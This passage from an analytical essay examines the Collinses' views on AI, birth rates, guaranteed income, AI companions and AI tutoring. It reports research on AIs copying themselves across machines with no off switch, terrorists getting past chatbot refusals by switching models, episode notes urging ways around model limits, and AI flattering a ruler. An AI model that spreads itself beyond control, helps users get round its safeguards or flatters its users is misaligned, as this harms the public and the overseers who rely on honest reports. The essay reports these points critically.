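Even if he is right, this gives people only a reason to keep quiet about the danger, not evidence that AI is safe. It supports the critics' case, since an AI that killed them would be doing what they had warned about. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that AIs broadly want to be good.

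### "Woke 3.0" and the right

By August 2026, Malcolm was telling reporters that pronatalism was "not the fight right now". The couple now see AI as the centre of the culture war, and call opposition to it "Woke 3.0". Malcolm had an AI compare left-wing posts on X, and it found far more hostility to AI than traditionally woke content. The method is rough, and he suspects that bots are behind some of the hostility. Simone's main example is Hank Green, a popular educational YouTuber who apologized to his fans for relying on ChatGPT in his research and said he would produce less. She thinks people who reject AI are "intentionally opting into a permanent underclass".

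Some of the hostility is ugly. Simone says a streamer who released a cheap AI tool for making animated avatars received death threats. But applying the label to critics doesn't answer their objections. The Collinses themselves note that there is almost no overlap between people who hate AI and people who fear it will kill everyone. The writer Katherine Dee, whom they quote at length, calls many of the complaints "perfectly legitimate".

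Malcolm counts himself among the effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and says they have merged with the online right. Dee expects both left and right to have factions for and against technology. Malcolm says she is wrong and that the anti-tech right has failed to win support. Simone thinks its members are so offline that their opinion "doesn't really matter".

That seems too quick. At the National Conservatism conference in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told Palantir's chief technology officer that the AI industry has almost nothing in common with the movement. Michael Toscano, who works on technology and family policy, warned against sacrificing children's happiness to beat China, an argument one might expect pronatalists to take seriously. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, called AI a "bottomless pit" in his closing remarks,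 to loud applause.

The Trump administration has also been willing to restrain AI companies. It forced Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models and asked OpenAI to delay a release, according to the show notes for another Collins and Collins episode, *How AI Revolutionized Terrorism*. The notes don't say whether the couple approve.

The Collinses would rather monitor people than restrict AI models. One episode is about Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The men said they had used chatbots to plan attacks and fix weapons, and once to work out how to jump a trench on motorcycles. Simone finds this "really dangerous", and Malcolm adds that AI helps people most where they have the least skill. Yet the episode's notes conclude that "There's no way to make AI safe", tell listeners to "Use AI or die",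 and recommend finding ways around the models' limits. The episode's description calls serious monitoring outside the home "non-negotiable".

Their own notes suggest that limits have some effect. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, tried thousands of prompts from real terrorism cases on more than two dozen models. The models fully refused only 57% of the time overall. They turned down about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. A gap that large suggests companies could strengthen their weaker safeguards. The fighters also kept accounts with several AI companies so that they could try another model if one refused. The agents Malcolm plans for RFAB would make that switch automatically.

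### The case for a pause

The best argument for a pause is that some mistakes can't be undone. Air and colleagues warn that there is "no single off switch" once an AI is spreading from machine to machine. In their tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. Pausing the training of more powerful models would give people time to secure their servers and find out whether AIs keep their promises. If Malcolm is right about AI values, a pause would delay the benefits of AI by some years, which could mean a great many deaths, but continuing at full speed could kill everyone if he is wrong.

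Malcolm himself thinks AIs can be vindictive and that weaker ones are easy to mislead, which would be reason enough to be careful even if AIs didn't have alien goals.

A pause would also have serious problems. It wouldn't remove the models people have already downloaded, and if only the most careful companies stopped, the others would overtake them. To work well, it would need the United States and China to agree to it and check on each other, which would be very hard. But Malcolm's plan also depends on all the powerful parties keeping an agreement, and many of those parties would be AIs.

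## What do they expect AI to do to families, work and the human species?

The Collinses expect many countries to run short of people and AI to take over much of the work people do. In *What Does A Birth Rate Collapse Future Look Like?*, they argue that AI will make things worse, faster, for many people, even though a country with too few workers could use machines instead.

Fewer births mean fewer taxpayers for each retired person, and Simone says US Social Security will be able to pay only 75 to 80% of what it owes from about 2033. Retired people won't vote to cut their own benefits, so she expects the government to print money, which would push up prices. Meanwhile, AI data centres are straining the power grid in several states, and she expects their owners' lobbyists to get them the electricity and water they want.

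Malcolm thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might come to the United States and China because they have AI companies to tax. He doubts other countries will manage it, and says much of Europe will look like South Africa within 25 years. The couple associate South Africa with power cuts and with gated estates for people who can afford private guards.

That forecast leaves out trade. People in most countries fly on airliners built elsewhere, and a European country could likewise buy AI services from abroad to care for its old people and run its offices. The work would get done, though the profits and most of the tax on them would go elsewhere.

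The couple use Detroit as their example of an emptying city. Malcolm says abandoned houses there turned to rubble in about 15 years. He explains that nobody wants to maintain a building that is losing value, so once people expect decline, prices collapse. But Detroit emptied because people moved away, many only to the suburbs. Japan is a better guide to what low birth rates do. Its population has been falling for over 15 years and it has millions of empty homes, yet Tokyo is still crowded.

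Malcolm also describes a stranger outcome in which AI maintains the roads and buildings after most people have gone. In this scenario, drones police the empty streets and the only busy neighbourhood is Orthodox Jewish.

### Do birth rates still matter?

A country needs fewer new workers if machines can do the work, but the Collinses care about birth rates mostly because they affect which cultures survive. Malcolm warns that if China finds a way to raise its birth rate and other countries don't, Chinese culture will shape the humans who settle the stars.

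This only partly answers the effective altruists who told a forum commenter that AI will arrive before fertility trends matter. A child born today won't be an adult until the mid-2040s. If AI settles humanity's future before then, the adults already alive will have made the important choices. The Collinses' argument depends on the number of people in each culture still mattering for a long time after powerful AI arrives.

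Malcolm says that at Italy's birth rate of 1.18 children per woman, 100 Italians will have only about 20 great-grandchildren. His arithmetic is correct if the rate stays the same for three generations. Each generation would be 59% the size of the one before, so 100 Italians would have 59 children, 35 grandchildren and about 20 great-grandchildren.

In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be only slightly lower in 2100. *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area?*, an EA Forum post by someone who had heard the couple on a podcast, checked some of their figures and located the population problem almost everywhere except Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

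The Collinses expect religious groups to inherit the future because these groups keep having children when other people stop. In Mercator's *The pro-family power couple and their out-of-the-box approach to population decline*, they call new and fortified religions "the only realistic solution". But they don't welcome every growing group. Simone told the podcast Clearer Thinking that high birth rates are linked to poverty and poor education for women, and that she promotes pronatalism partly to protect women's rights. She wants a much broader mix of people to have descendants.

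A community with a high birth rate won't necessarily grow, because children can leave. If couples average six children and half of those children leave, the community still grows by half each generation. If they average four, it only holds steady. The Collinses once calculated that if each of their descendants had at least eight children for 11 generations, the family would outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since 8^11 is about 8.6 billion, but the family would fall far short if its young people made the same choices as most others for just a few generations. Birth rates in religious groups can also fall. Utah, the most heavily Mormon state, long had one of the highest birth rates in America, but its rate is now below replacement level.

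Richard Gibson, a Texan critic summarized in BioEdge (2025), says pronatalism offers an individual answer to a problem that needs "systemic, global action". He thinks people avoid having children because climate change makes the future look bleak and they can't afford to be parents. The Collinses reply that "You can't buy fertility". Finland is some evidence for this, since it gives parents generous help and still has a very low birth rate. Gibson is right that a few large families won't change a country's birth rate. But a new religion isn't really an individual solution, and it would need many converts to work.

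### Income after work

In *Does AI Make Communism Feasible?*, Collins and Collins disagree about what happens to people who no longer have jobs. Simone thinks AI could run small communist communities because it could collect the information about people's needs that Soviet planners lacked. Communist officials also fought over the property they seized, but she thinks nobody will fight over people who own nothing. She imagines that rich people who feel bad about leaving everyone else behind will tell their AI to build "human reserves" with homes, food and something useful to do. She expects this only after existing governments collapse.

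Malcolm thinks the reserves would go wrong and their owners wouldn't notice. He says communism fails mostly because it rewards people who use public resources to strengthen their own position, and who gradually push out those who don't. He thinks AI wouldn't change this, and would probably flatter a ruler who asked whether his policies were working. He compares the reserves to California, where he says homeless people live worse than elsewhere despite all the money spent on them. California's high rents weaken the comparison, but his point about flattery is good.

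Malcolm is just as critical of people who want no central power. The libertarian Stefan Molyneux once told him that everyone would rise up against anyone who tried to take over. Malcolm replied that history shows people don't. That is awkward for him, because the Covenant relies on its members to rise up against a dangerous AI.

His own solution is to put an austere group with something like religious fervour in charge, such as dedicated Techno-Puritans, who would have no interest in luxury or in power for its own sake. But people can fake fervour to get power, and sincere believers can be terrible rulers. The Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia were devoted to their cause, and 1.5 to 2 million people died under them, according to the episode's notes.

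#### The cash study

Malcolm's main evidence against UBI is a study that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. Low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. According to Malcolm, they ended up with less money than people who received nothing, and spent their extra time only on recreation. He calls it "just a disaster", and accuses the research team of misrepresenting the results to hide the failure.

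In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Excluding the payments, the first group's income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the second group's, but the payments added $12,000 a year, so they still had far more to live on. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent the largest share of that time on leisure. A companion paper on household finances found that the first group had more savings but also more debt, so they ended up about as wealthy as the comparison group.

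Malcolm is therefore right about leisure but wrong that the money made people poorer. His accusation doesn't hold up either, because Vivalt and colleagues say in their summary that people worked less and that other productive activities didn't make up for it. The study also can't settle the question he uses it for, because working less is a drawback when there are jobs to do but is hard to call a failure if AI does them.

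#### OpenAI's plan

In *OpenAI Releases a "Plan" for Humans Once We Are No Longer Needed*, Collins and Collins discuss a policy paper that OpenAI published in April 2026. Their title overstates the paper's position, since the show notes quote proposals to trial a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and to reward firms that keep and retrain their staff, which would make little sense if nobody had a job. But the paper does prepare for heavy job losses. It suggests taxing capital more and perhaps automated labour, expanding unemployment benefits when needed, and creating a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds that some of the help would start automatically.

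In their notes, the Collinses approve of some of this, including benefits that workers keep when they change employers. They say the existing safety net "WON'T WORK AT SCALE". They also point out that OpenAI might gain from the wealth fund, because no government would want AI companies to fail if every citizen's finances depended on them. Futurism similarly complains that the fund would tie people's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. This risk depends on what the fund buys, since shares across the whole economy would be much safer than shares in a few AI companies.

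The notes also express doubt about whether OpenAI is serious, because no details could be found of a workshop it had promised. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that in August the company chose 14 outside projects to develop the ideas. One will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation declines. The projects share $1 million, or about $70,000 each on average, plus free use of OpenAI's models. That will pay for some useful reports, due in 2027, but not for a trial of a wealth fund.

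### AI companions

The Collinses want their children to have AI friends as well as AI teachers. In *Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI*, they write, "We're declaring bankruptcy on humans," though they make exceptions for siblings, apprenticeships, public life and dating. They already keep a list of suitable families and plan a modern version of the London Season, the round of parties where upper-class English families used to find matches for their children.

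Dating needs an exception because good AI companions could easily reduce the number of families, since someone who mainly wants company may stop looking for a partner. Malcolm says that influencers who reach 35 without a spouse or children are "not gonna exist in the future", and Simone thinks the people who matter are those who still want children despite AI and everything else. By this reasoning, AI companions will reduce the number of people who have no strong reason to start a family, and the Collinses are trying to give their own children such a reason.

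They build AI characters anyway, and not only for children. Malcolm says a user's AI girlfriend on RFAB could earn enough to support him. Simone says the AI would have to invent an identity or use his. She also thinks a companion with a life of its own "adds so much richness", whether it is an employee or a spouse. Such a companion could talk about things other than the user and might flatter him less. It would also be more like a real partner, and so more likely to compete with one.

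The couple say studies show that AI companions reduce loneliness as well as people do. Julian De Freitas and colleagues did find, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. But they measured feelings over a week at most. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the companion made no significant difference to people's social lives.

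Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) got less reassuring results from a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. They chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure effects on marriage or births.

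They also studied adults, while the Collinses are talking about children. Science Friday warns that companions can encourage dangerous behaviour, especially in children and teenagers. The Collinses mention that some users grieved as if they had lost a loved one when companion apps closed, and they take this as a sign of how deep the relationships were. A parent might reasonably see that grief as a warning, because a company could also shut down an AI that their child considers a best friend.

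### The school and the tutoring trials

The couple's education project predates the current chatbots. *Institute Promotes New Model of Gifted Education* (Young, April 2022) described the Collins Institute for the Gifted as a homeschool curriculum about to launch. Students would work mostly on projects that suited their interests, and some could join a kind of travelling boarding school. In *Our Attempt to Fix Education*, Collins and Collins later described a system that tests students with AI-generated questions and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. "Proctors" would judge how well students got on with others in their community.

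AI now does much of the teaching as well. Parrhesia.io lays out skills from primary school to postgraduate level as a branching tree. Each skill has an AI tutor that uses questions to lead students to the answer and assesses them. Wizling.ai talks to children who can't read yet, using their names and interests to steer them towards a subject their parents have chosen. The couple call this "aristocratic tutoring", after an essay by the writer Erik Hoel about the private tutors who taught many historical geniuses. The Collinses think AI can now offer such tutoring to everyone, which Hoel thought nobody could do.

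They give no figures on what children have learned from either app. They cite research in which homeschooled children had better social skills than schoolchildren, but parents who homeschool differ from other parents in many ways, and no study can adjust for every difference.

Three randomized trials from 2026 are more useful, and their results differ widely. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June) found that eight weeks with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is over a year of typical progress there, and would move an average student past about 10% of the class. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August) found that Khan Academy's exercises produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar with and without the AI tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of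 Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials differed in too many ways to show exactly why. But teachers led the sessions in the trial that worked best, whereas the Collinses want AI to do most of the teaching. A tutor that helps children work out answers may teach better than one that supplies them, but children still have to keep using it, and in Tennessee most didn't. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, which is encouraging for a school for the gifted but less so for the hope of giving everyone a prince's education. The couple could test their own apps quite cheaply by giving half the interested families access now and the other half a year later, then comparing the children.

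### Descendants of several kinds

In the long run, the Collinses expect humanity to split. In her notes on communism, Simone imagines a ruling elite that separates itself while AI looks after everyone else. Embryo screening could make that division biological if some groups choose their children's genes and others don't. When Simone says "reproductive choice", she means the freedom to screen and enhance embryos, or to refuse to. Malcolm thinks artificial wombs that can carry a human baby to term are at least six years away, and both dismissed news that a Chinese scientist was building a pregnant robot. Malcolm fears that China will use artificial wombs to produce citizens for the state. The couple also speculate about governments that engineer people to need a drug only the state can make, so that they can't leave.

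Genetic change would be slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the best-scoring embryo from a typical batch would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better tests may increase that gain, but each round of selection still takes a generation, while AI models improve every few months. Enhanced humans may soon have little to contribute to any alliance with AIs.

The couple also see AIs as our descendants, which offer people another way to leave something behind. In *How Europe's Relation With AI Is Erasing It From History*, they argue that AI will forget cultures that keep their data from it. Malcolm blames Europe's privacy law, but that law covers personal data, and AI models have learned plenty from European books and newspapers. His argument also complicates his views on childless people. He says volume of writing is what gets an AI's attention, so a childless influencer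 who publishes every day may shape future AIs more than a parent of eight who writes nothing.

The couple hope Techno-Puritanism can hold people together through these changes. In *The Technology Behind the Soul*, they write that only the material world exists, and that God acts in it through technology far beyond ours. Believers learn about God by studying the world and testing their predictions. Malcolm distrusts meditation, ritual and psychedelics because he thinks they produce beliefs that predict events less well than those formed by sober thought. When two mystics disagree, neither can prove the other wrong, so the more popular one wins. The couple think this would be especially dangerous in a closed place such as a spaceship. Their faith is too new to show whether such a sober religion can inspire large families.

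On these views, a good successor doesn't have to be biologically human. It would keep learning about reality, care about something beyond its own pleasure, leave descendants and respect the autonomy of other minds. But these aims can conflict, because a group that respects its neighbours' autonomy may lose out to one that doesn't, and the Collinses often treat dying out as proof of a bad culture.

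Their standard also leaves out whether life is good for those who live it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, which he called a "Disneyland without children". Malcolm would probably say this won't happen, because he thinks AIs are sentient in much the way we are. But he regards pleasure and pain as accidents of evolution, so if he is wrong about AI sentience, it is hard to see what he could say such a future lacks.
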